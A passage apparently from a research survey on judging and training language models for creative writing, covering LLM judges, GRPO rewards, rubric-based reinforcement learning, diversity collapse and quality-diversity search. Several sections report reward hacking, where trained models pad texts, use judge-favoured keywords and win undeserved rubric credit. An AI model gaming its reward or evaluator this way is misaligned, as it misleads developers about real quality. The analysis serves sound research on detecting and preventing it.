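Pairwise comparison removes the ceiling, because the judge can't give both texts full marks, but tests of it have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite an evaluator that compared stories with a reference text and agreed with human preferences on up to 75% of pairs. In *CLIN*, by contrast, choosing between a text and a reference was less reliable than scoring each text alone, and the results varied greatly with the reference. Moëll reviews earlier work that also found judges to be sensitive to the order of the two texts and to tend to favour longer ones. Anyone using pairs should show each pair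 in both orders, keep the lengths similar and hide the authors' names.

*CLIN* tried to calibrate judges by giving them examples with human scores, but this generally reduced their agreement with people. It also cites LitBench, a collection of human preferences between stories, on which specially trained reward models beat judges that were only prompted. Training on many preferences is therefore better supported than showing a few examples. Choosing among existing judges by their agreement with people, as Tourajmehr and colleagues did, takes fewer resources and also has some support. But the people in these studies were mostly not literary experts, and a judge calibrated on general readers will reproduce their taste.

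Model judges have to be calibrated against human judgments, because agreement among models is little evidence that readers would agree with them. *SAGE* (2026) reports more than 94% agreement in a system that reviews its literary judgments over several rounds, but GPT-5-mini made every judgment, so the figure shows that the system is consistent, not that readers would agree with it. In *CLIN*, neither a majority vote nor a debate among models from different developers (Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude) clearly improved on the best single judge.

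The evidence only partly supports using a judge from another model family. GPT-4o tended to rate the Persian texts by GPT-3.5, a model from the same developer, above the human ones, which was one reason Tourajmehr and colleagues preferred Claude. But Llama gave perfect scores to stories by models from five other developers, so choosing a judge from another family is not enough by itself. A stronger test would have several models judge the same stories, including their own, and compare each model's preferences with those of readers.

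Another useful check is to reword the prompt and see whether the ranking changes. *CLIN* paraphrased its questions and found that Claude's new fluency scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with its old ones, while the correlation for DeepSeek-V3's originality scores was 0.64. A judge whose scores change this much after a paraphrase can't be measuring the criterion very precisely, even if it agrees well with people under one wording.

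*Is the Judge Its Twin?* checked judges by pairing intact stories with three kinds of planted failure: the same words in random order, the first sentence alone, and a story written for a different prompt. Some judges failed this check under one wording. The check is still an easy one, since shuffled words break the grammar, while Heilig's nonsense mostly sounds like literature. A harder check would include sentences like his and passages damaged by degrees, as in Moëll's experiment. Failing such checks can rule a judge out, but passing them doesn't show that it is good, because none of these studies tested whether judges that pass agree better with readers.

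Planted nonsense also loses its value once it is public. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his exact phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects someone at OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognise them. Evaluators should therefore write new nonsense for each test and keep it private.

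## What happens when the score becomes a training reward

A judge that overrates some kind of nonsense does little harm when it scores only ordinary stories, since few of them contain that nonsense. Training a generator on the judge's scores makes the generator produce more of whatever the judge overrates, so a small initial mismatch between the scores and the stories' quality can grow as training continues.

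### The training loop

Most recent systems that train language models to write use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, often six to eight.
2. A reward model, or a language-model judge with a rubric, scores each output.
3. The program compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average, usually in units of the group's standard deviation, to get the output's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
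4. The program adjusts the model so that outputs with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative advantage become less likely, with a limit on the change in any one round.

Suppose three poems about rain score 9, 8 and 2. The average is 6.33, and the advantages are 0.86, 0.54 and −1.40, so the model becomes more likely to write poems like the first two. Only relative scores matter, so the best of three bad poems also gets a positive advantage. The next round starts from the updated model, but the judge usually stays the same.

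Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, work out when such a round should help. If a judge picks the better-looking of two outputs, the average gain in true quality over taking one at random is

$$\text{gain} = \mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two outputs. The judge's skill, $\nu$, is its probability of picking the better output minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A small, idealised training step on the judge's preferences provably improves average quality in proportion to this gain.

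The gain disappears if the outputs become equally good or the judge can no longer identify the better one. It turns negative if the judge starts to rank the worse output higher. Training can cause any of these changes because it changes which outputs the judge compares.

### Why errors concentrate on novel outputs

An invented example shows why novel outputs are a particular risk. Assume that true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for familiar and novel items alike. The score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar items and 1.5 for novel ones, because the reward model has seen fewer examples like them. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, the expected true value of an item with score $s$ is

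$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+\sigma^2}$$

A familiar item that scores 2 has an expected value of 2/1.25 = 1.6. A novel item that scores 3 ranks higher, but its expected value is only 3/3.25 = 0.92. It would have to score 5.2 to match the familiar item's expected value.

The effect is stronger among the highest scores. If half of all outputs are novel, about 93% of those scoring above 3 will be novel, even though novel outputs are no better on average. A developer who looked only at these outputs might conclude that novelty and value are correlated.

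These assumptions are fairly favorable to the judge. Because the errors average zero, a higher score still means a higher expected value among novel items, so selection is inefficient but not harmful. Real errors can be biased, as when a judge gives high scores to pseudo-literary nonsense. If the judge overrated novel items by one point on average, the expected value of the item that scored 3 would fall to 0.62. A developer could lower the scores of unfamiliar outputs to compensate, but would need human ratings of such outputs to know by how much.

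The direction of a verifier's errors also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the damage from training on flawed verifiers in experiments where a program could calculate the true reward exactly. The damage closely followed the verifier's selection error, and it rose 2.3 times as steeply when the verifier was too generous as when it was too strict. This is probably because a generator can learn to repeat an output that earns undeserved credit, while an overly strict verifier only fails to reward some good outputs.

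### Hacking a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this process in detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and scientific questions rather than creative writing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to give open-ended answers. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A second language model, the verifier, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

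The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. The researchers did not use the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) in training.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. No one could have told from the weak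 verifier's own scores that training should stop.

The large difference in results after training would have been hard to predict from a test on a fixed batch of answers, where the weak verifier scored only about four points below the strong one and the panel. The researchers compared all three with medical experts, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weak verifier scored 76.3 out of 100, the strong one 80.2 and the panel 80.5.

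The verifier's false credits fell fairly evenly into three types. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36%), credited a claim the answer never stated (35%), or accepted something vaguely related in place of the specific claim (29%). The strong verifier made the same mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

However, even a perfect verifier can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

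| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics is probably the reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Over training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, since they did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

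The label "rubric-free" is also slightly misleading, because the judges were still given criteria, just different ones. Their instructions listed five qualities to rate, including conciseness, and asked for special attention to factual correctness. No people compared the answers, but I expect most patients would agree with the judges that rated an answer lower when it was nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

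Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using another judge. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. It detects when the model stops learning to meet the rubric, so it can't detect an incomplete rubric.

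A rubric for stories could easily have the same imbalance, because asking for vivid images is easier than listing all the ways they become tiresome. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the known results of training on rubrics. It introduces a testbed in which researchers plant a bias in the judge and watch how the generator learns to exploit it.

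### Padding and favoured keywords

In long writing, length is another easy target for a generator. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words, with three equally weighted rewards. If the target was 3,000 words, the length reward gave full marks to an essay of 2,700 to 3,300 words and half marks to one of 1,350. A reward model trained on human preferences scored writing quality. The format reward checked the output's structure and penalised repetition.

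The penalty for repetition was necessary because a model can reach a length target by repeating nearly the same paragraph. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model still padded its texts by paraphrasing itself. It also used "expert-like" keywords that the writing reward model scored highly. The keywords look like a case of causal Goodhart, since adding specialist terms doesn't make writing good.

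### Penalties for broken instructions

One remedy is to combine the quality reward with a check that is harder to fool. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained a writing reward model on 200,000 pairs of responses in which people had picked the better one. A second model checks explicit instructions, such as a word limit. If an output breaks any instruction, the program subtracts enough points to put it below the group's average. For $n$ outputs, of which $k$ break an instruction, the smallest sufficient penalty is

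$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the outputs that break an instruction and $\gamma$ is how far below the average they must fall. Suppose the rain poem that scored 8 exceeds a four-line limit, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, so the scores become 9, 4 and 2, with an average of 5. Training now makes the overlong poem less likely, however good it is. A fixed average of quality and obedience could still have rewarded it.

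The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude 4 Sonnet scored the writing, and automatic checks such as word counts measured obedience to instructions.

| Training reward | Writing quality | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Instruction check only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

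The model trained only on the writing reward received the highest reward-model scores during training, but its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens and it followed instructions less well. RLMR limited response length.

The human evidence is less clear. On 200 tasks, people preferred RLMR's output to the writing-only model's 45.5% of the time and to the fixed-average model's 33.5% of the time. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. The method is also limited to requirements that a checker can verify. Any score for a poem's originality still comes from the writing reward model, which a generator can exploit while staying within every word limit.

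### Reward models that explain their verdicts

Another approach is to improve the reward model. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built one that writes an analysis of two stories, covering qualities such as coherence and originality, before choosing between them. Professional screenwriters had judged more than 4,000 pairs of stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair, and the researchers kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdicts matched the screenwriters' whichever story came first. They trained the reward model on these analyses, then trained it on further pairs with a reward for each correct verdict.

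On 500 new pairs, it agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model of the same size, which gives only a number, agreed with them 54.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If that model is typical, many creative-writing rewards may contain very little information about what experts like.

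Li and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter story generator on the new reward. On 300 prompts, people preferred its stories to those the same model wrote before this training 72.4% of the time. They preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time. When the researchers changed only the reward model, people preferred the version trained with explanations to the one trained with plain scores 62.7% of the time.

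This is good evidence that training with the better reward model improved the stories, but not that the explanations were the reason. The analyses came from Gemini, so the reward model also learned from a much stronger model's view of each story. Some of its training pairs were labeled by agreement among models such as Gemini and Claude, without human judgment. A model's stated reasons can also be a poor guide to what determines its scores, as Moëll found with DeepSeek R1. The 68.3% accuracy was measured on stories written before the generator trained against this reward, so the reward model could be less accurate on stories the generator wrote later.

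### A story rubric with heavy penalties

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric that allows much larger total penalties than the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. A story can earn up to 100 points for six strengths, such as character and voice, and lose up to 151 for ten faults, such as predictability, generic language and over-explanation. *POLARIS* added the penalty for overwrought language after models trained towards the strengths wrote purple prose. It also had to reduce the scores of short stories, because the judge had fewer sentences in which to find faults.

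For each prompt, the model being trained (Qwen3.5-9B) writes five stories, and the program adds a sixth by a human author. Gemini 3 Flash scores all six. The human story usually scores higher, especially early in training, so the model has a better example to learn from even when its own stories are equally mediocre. The training used 1,388 stories from published anthologies and cost just under $500.

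GPT-5.4 used the same rubric to score stories written for new prompts. The average score rose from 18.5 before training to 52.1 after, compared with 68.7 for human stories. Training without the human examples still raised the average to 49.7, so most of the improvement came from the rubric and the training loop.

Two people also rated 60 outputs without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's outputs to the original model's 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and rated them about level with those of a model three times as large. But they complained of heavy, jargon-filled language and contradictory details. In a story about a hacker on a first date, the narrator thinks "Zero packet loss. Connection stable." One rater liked the idea but found the story "buried under a bit too much jargon". The penalty for overwrought language evidently did not eliminate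 it, at least for these readers.

### Changing the criteria during training

When a rubric stays fixed, the generator has time to learn the rubric's weaknesses. Motwani and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. In another run with a full, fixed rubric, the reward approached its maximum, but comparisons with the original model's stories showed no consistent improvement.

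The Rubric Curriculum RL method adds a new criterion every 100 training steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares eight stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward for that criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For example, a story that beats five of the other seven on plot gets 5/7, or 0.71. Unlike absolute scores, these rewards can't all rise to the maximum, because a story can win a comparison only if another story loses it.

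Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. They also judged the trained model's story more interesting and original 66.1% of the time and more coherent 61.5% of the time, so the training doesn't seem to have improved one quality by worsening the other.

It is less clear that changing the criteria was responsible. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each version to the original model on FictionBench, a set of story prompts.

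| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding criteria gradually helped a little with pairwise comparisons and not at all with absolute scores. The benefit was clearer on another writing benchmark, where adding criteria gradually raised the rating under pairwise comparison from 1,195 to 1,577. The human study included only the full method and the original model, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed.

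The order of the criteria seems to matter little. The researchers put originality last to keep the model from pursuing novelty at the expense of coherence, but three random orders did as well or better on FictionBench (73.9% to 81.0%).

The researchers also tried rewarding novelty directly, with a bonus for stories whose internal representations differed from those of the other stories for the same prompt. This lowered the FictionBench win rate from 73.9% to 60.0%. Adding a usefulness bonus, for stories that helped the model predict the others, raised it only to 66.0%. Both versions scored slightly higher on a benchmark that requires stories to include particular elements. The two bonuses partly conflict, because a story that helps predict the others probably resembles them.

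### Evaluators that resemble the trainer

If the same judge supplies the reward and tests the result, a higher test score may only mean that the generator has learned to write what that judge scores highly. LongWriter-Zero is exposed to this problem because its writing reward model is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B, and Wu and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge on the benchmark that tracked the system's progress. On that benchmark, the final system won nearly 80% of its comparisons with strong models such as DeepSeek-R1.

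Rajendhran and colleagues later tested LongWriter-Zero on their story rubric, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It scored −27.1, while the untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 18.5. They describe LongWriter-Zero's stories as running on with heavy repetition. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because LongWriter-Zero is an older model whose training covered many kinds of writing besides fiction, but the repetition is consistent with the padding its developers reported.

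One of POLARIS's tests has a similar overlap, because Gemini 3 Flash both supplied the training reward and judged the pairwise rankings. Those rankings put POLARIS third of 14 models on a creative-writing benchmark, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash itself. Rajendhran and colleagues argue that self-preference can't explain this, since the judge ranked its own stories lower. They are right, but a model trained on Gemini 3 Flash's rewards could well outrank it when Gemini 3 Flash is the judge. When GPT-5.4 scored stories on the same benchmark, POLARIS got 70.3, below the four leading commercial models in the comparison, which all scored at least 73.8. The two tests also differ in method, so the change of judge may not fully explain the difference in POLARIS's standing.

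Rubric Curriculum RL used a frozen copy of its starting model as the training judge and different models as test judges. All three test judges preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's, GPT-5.2 in 69.3% of comparisons, DeepSeek V3.2 in 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 59.2%. When Claude scored stories separately against a rubric, the trained model's average was slightly lower than the original's (40.0 against 40.8).

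Human readers avoid this overlap, and all four remedies included some human evaluation. But people evaluated only the finished models. To find out when drift begins, researchers would need people to compare stories from successive stages of training, including stages after the automatic score has stopped being informative.

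## Objectives defined over many outputs at once

A generator can score well on every output and still produce much the same thing each time. Suppose a thousand people ask for a poem about rain, and each gets the same good poem with a slightly different last line. Each reader may be satisfied, but the set would be little use to an editor who wanted a thousand poems for an anthology. A reward that scores outputs one at a time can't detect this problem. It only shows up in a measure of diversity, which is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. Novelty is different because it compares each output with a reference set. Ten clichés can differ greatly from one another without any being novel, and ten copies of an original poem have no diversity even though each is far from the reference set.

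### Evidence of sameness

*Creative or Uncreative Partner*, a preprint, reports a preregistered experiment at Penn State that randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o, a 2024 model (72 pairs). The pairs thought of unusual uses for everyday objects and wrote short stories, taking turns to go first. In an interview by McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A*, two of the researchers, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, say that pairs with the AI listed about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 for two people, and that the AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for human ideas. The AI's apparent advantage in originality disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

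When the researchers pooled everyone's ideas, those from people working with the AI were much more alike than those from people working with another person. This was true even when they counted only the participants' own contributions and left out their partners'. Beaty and Lai think the participants may have been less engaged when working with the AI. If so, part of the loss of variety comes from people making less effort, and a more varied model might not restore it.

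In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied models without human partners. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times each, and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Mixing several models may therefore add less diversity than hoped.

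Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, is too low a baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8, because any two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do seem to converge, but less than the raw similarities suggest.

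The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of answers, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving, so most answers shared a single metaphor. However, time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Nobody has yet measured how often people would choose a river if asked the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

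Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models and language-model judges against human judgments, collecting 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. The models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. This could reduce diversity, because a reward model that gives very different scores to two equally popular poems will train the generator to write only one of them.

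Some of this drop would occur even with a good reward model. Answers of similar quality leave little variation to predict, and an average of 25 conflicting ratings is less precise than an average of 25 similar ones. A useful comparison would be how well one group of people predicts another group's average on the same answers.

### The preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness to the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this habit into their judgments, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

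$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real worth and $\epsilon$ is noise. The probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ comes from the base model, before preference training, and is a proxy for familiarity. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters favor the more predictable of two equally good responses.

Training on preferences usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best generator under that objective is

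$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several responses are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them, and only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model opens a rain poem with one of three equally good images, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 5, and the probabilities become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, so a small bias almost eliminates two good openings. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more accurately.

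*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the more predictable response more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. But equally correct responses can differ in clarity or detail, and clear writing may well be more predictable, so some of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing. The responses also came from a general set of requests, and the effect could differ in size for poems.

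Typicality bias is unlikely to be the only cause of diversity collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds, across three versions of Olmo 3, that the same training method can reduce diversity by different amounts depending on the data. Collapse also isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match.

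Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. This raised an embedding-based measure of diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One output per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
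|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that adding probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, just asking for all the answers. The probabilities seem to help more with poems and stories.

### Novelty search

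A model asked for five poems can make them differ from one another, but it may give the next person who asks the same five. To avoid this, a program can keep an archive of its earlier outputs and reward each new one for differing from them. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the objective and rewarded only novelty.

They did this because an objective can mislead a search. Imagine a robot in a maze that earns a higher score the closer it gets to the exit. A dead end right beside the exit will score better than the long corridor that leads out, so selection keeps sending robots into the dead end. Novelty search works as follows:

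1. Create a varied population of robot controllers, run each one, and record its behaviour, such as where the robot ends up.
2. Score each controller by how far its behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the population and the archive.
3. Copy the controllers with the highest scores, with small random changes, and add some of the novel behaviours to the archive.
4. Repeat until a robot happens to reach the exit.

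*NOVELEAT*, which describes a later method that combines novelty search with an objective, gives the score as the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_i$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In novelty search, once several robots have reached a dead end in a maze, another robot that ends there scores almost nothing, so the search has to explore elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search significantly outperformed a search for the objective in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

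Searching for novelty alone works more easily in a maze than in poetry. The walls limit where a robot can go, so a search that keeps finding new places will probably find the exit eventually. The objective no longer guides the search, but the search can still stop when the robot reaches the exit, and a poem has no equivalent test.

According to *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. In a maze with no outer wall, for example, robots could earn high novelty scores forever by wandering into the surrounding field. A poetry generator could do the same by producing random strings of words.

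Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search as a fix in 2010. A candidate that fails some basic requirement gets a novelty score of zero and can't reproduce. For poems, the requirement might be grammatical English. The requirement sets a minimum level of value, and novelty decides among the candidates that meet it. This level is hard to choose, because the search has no guidance until a candidate meets it, but a very loose requirement lets the search drift into grammatical nonsense.

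### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for the best example of each of many kinds. Mouret and Clune's version, MAP-Elites, has two ingredients that the user must supply. One is a performance score. The other is a set of features that divide the possible outputs into cells, such as a robot's height and weight. The program then works as follows:

1. Generate some random candidates and put each in the cell that matches its features.
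2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's features and performance.
4. Put the copy in its cell if the cell is empty or the copy performs better than the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out.

Suppose the features of a rain poem are its form (rhymed or free verse) and its mood (sad or cheerful), and a judge scores its quality out of 10. The table shows the best score in each of the four cells during a hypothetical search.

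| New poem | Rhymed, sad | Rhymed, cheerful | Free, sad | Free, cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random poems | 6 | empty | 4 | empty |
| Rhymed, cheerful, scores 3 (from rhymed, sad) | 6 | 3 | 4 | empty |
| Rhymed, cheerful, scores 7 (from rhymed, cheerful) | 6 | 7 | 4 | empty |
| Rhymed, sad, scores 5 (from free, sad) | 6 | 7 | 4 | empty |
| Free, cheerful, scores 5 (from rhymed, cheerful) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
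| Free, sad, scores 8 (from free, cheerful) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

A search that kept only the two best poems would have thrown away the cheerful poem that scored 3. MAP-Elites kept it because its cell was empty, and it became an ancestor of the archive's best poem, which is in a different cell. Mouret and Clune call such a move between cells "goal switching". They cite an experiment by Anh Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

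The value of the whole archive is the sum of its scores, here 6 + 7 + 8 + 5 = 26. A generator can't raise this total by repeating itself. A thousand copies of the best poem would get only 8, because they would all fall in the same cell, which holds only one poem.

### Where value comes back in

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both rely on someone's judgment of value in choosing the features. Dividing poems by form and mood assumes that readers care about these differences. If the features were the number of commas and the number of words beginning with "b", the program would fill its archive with poems that differ in ways no reader would notice. The number of cells also matters. With only four, the archive can't keep two sad poems in free verse, however different they are.

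Value also enters through any minimum requirement and through the score within each cell. An error in that score affects the entire archive. If the judge overrates ornate language, the search will fill the archive with poems that vary in form and mood but are all overwritten. Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback, introduced by Herbie Bradley and colleagues in 2023, is exposed to such errors in two places, because it uses language models both to score texts and to assign them to cells.

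### People and models as selectors

On Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's research group, visitors selected which images to evolve, as in the evolutionary art programs that Boden describes. They could also continue evolving images that other people had published.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley used images that visitors had discovered in this way as targets for an automatic search. The search used the same algorithm but failed to reproduce the images. One explanation is that an image's early ancestors often look nothing like it, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them.

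However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to objective-driven search, because the automatic search had to reach one particular picture, while Picbreeder's visitors could stop at anything that pleased them. The comparison supports using people's changing interests to explore, but it provides little evidence about searches with a broader objective, such as "any picture of an animal".

Picbreeder depends on choices made by many people. In 2015, Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune tried to replace those people with an image-recognition network, in a system called an Innovation Engine. The network was trained to recognise 1,000 categories of object. They ran MAP-Elites with one cell for each category, and scored each image by the network's confidence that it belonged to that category. Some of the resulting images were recognisable and attractive.

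The same researchers also used this kind of search to produce images that fooled the network, which *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) lists among the successes of MAP-Elites. The network labelled the images as familiar objects with almost total confidence, though people saw static or abstract patterns. It had learned from photographs which features distinguish one category from another, and an image could have those features without looking like the object. Confidence was a fair proxy for recognisability among photographs, but the search produced images very unlike photographs. Even recognisability itself would have been a poor proxy for how interesting an image is, since a dull picture of a baseball is easy to recognise.

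OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model's judgment of what is interesting to choose which tasks an artificial agent should practise next. An agent that only practises whatever it is still improving at can spend its time on trivial variations, such as collecting slightly different numbers of the same object. OMNI therefore gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to identify others that would be interesting. Because the judgment depends on the agent's record, a task can stop being interesting once the agent has mastered something similar. The judgment is still a proxy, and a search that optimised hard enough for it could presumably find worthless tasks that the language model rates as interesting.

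### Training language models for diversity

Developers can also change which examples a language model learns from. In ordinary preference training, the model learns from pairs in which one response is better than the other. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues, selects the pairs differently, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to preserve responses that are good but rare.

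Suppose a model writes four poems, and a score of 0.5 counts as good:

| Poem | Quality | Common or rare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | common |
| B | 0.8 | rare |
| C | 0.3 | common |
| D | 0.2 | rare |

Ordinary training might teach the model to prefer A, a common good poem, to D, a rare bad one, which also teaches it to prefer common poems to rare ones. DivPO pairs the rarest good poem with the most common bad one, so the model learns to prefer B to C. The method gives up a little quality (0.8 instead of 0.9) and relies on the reward model to decide which poems are good.

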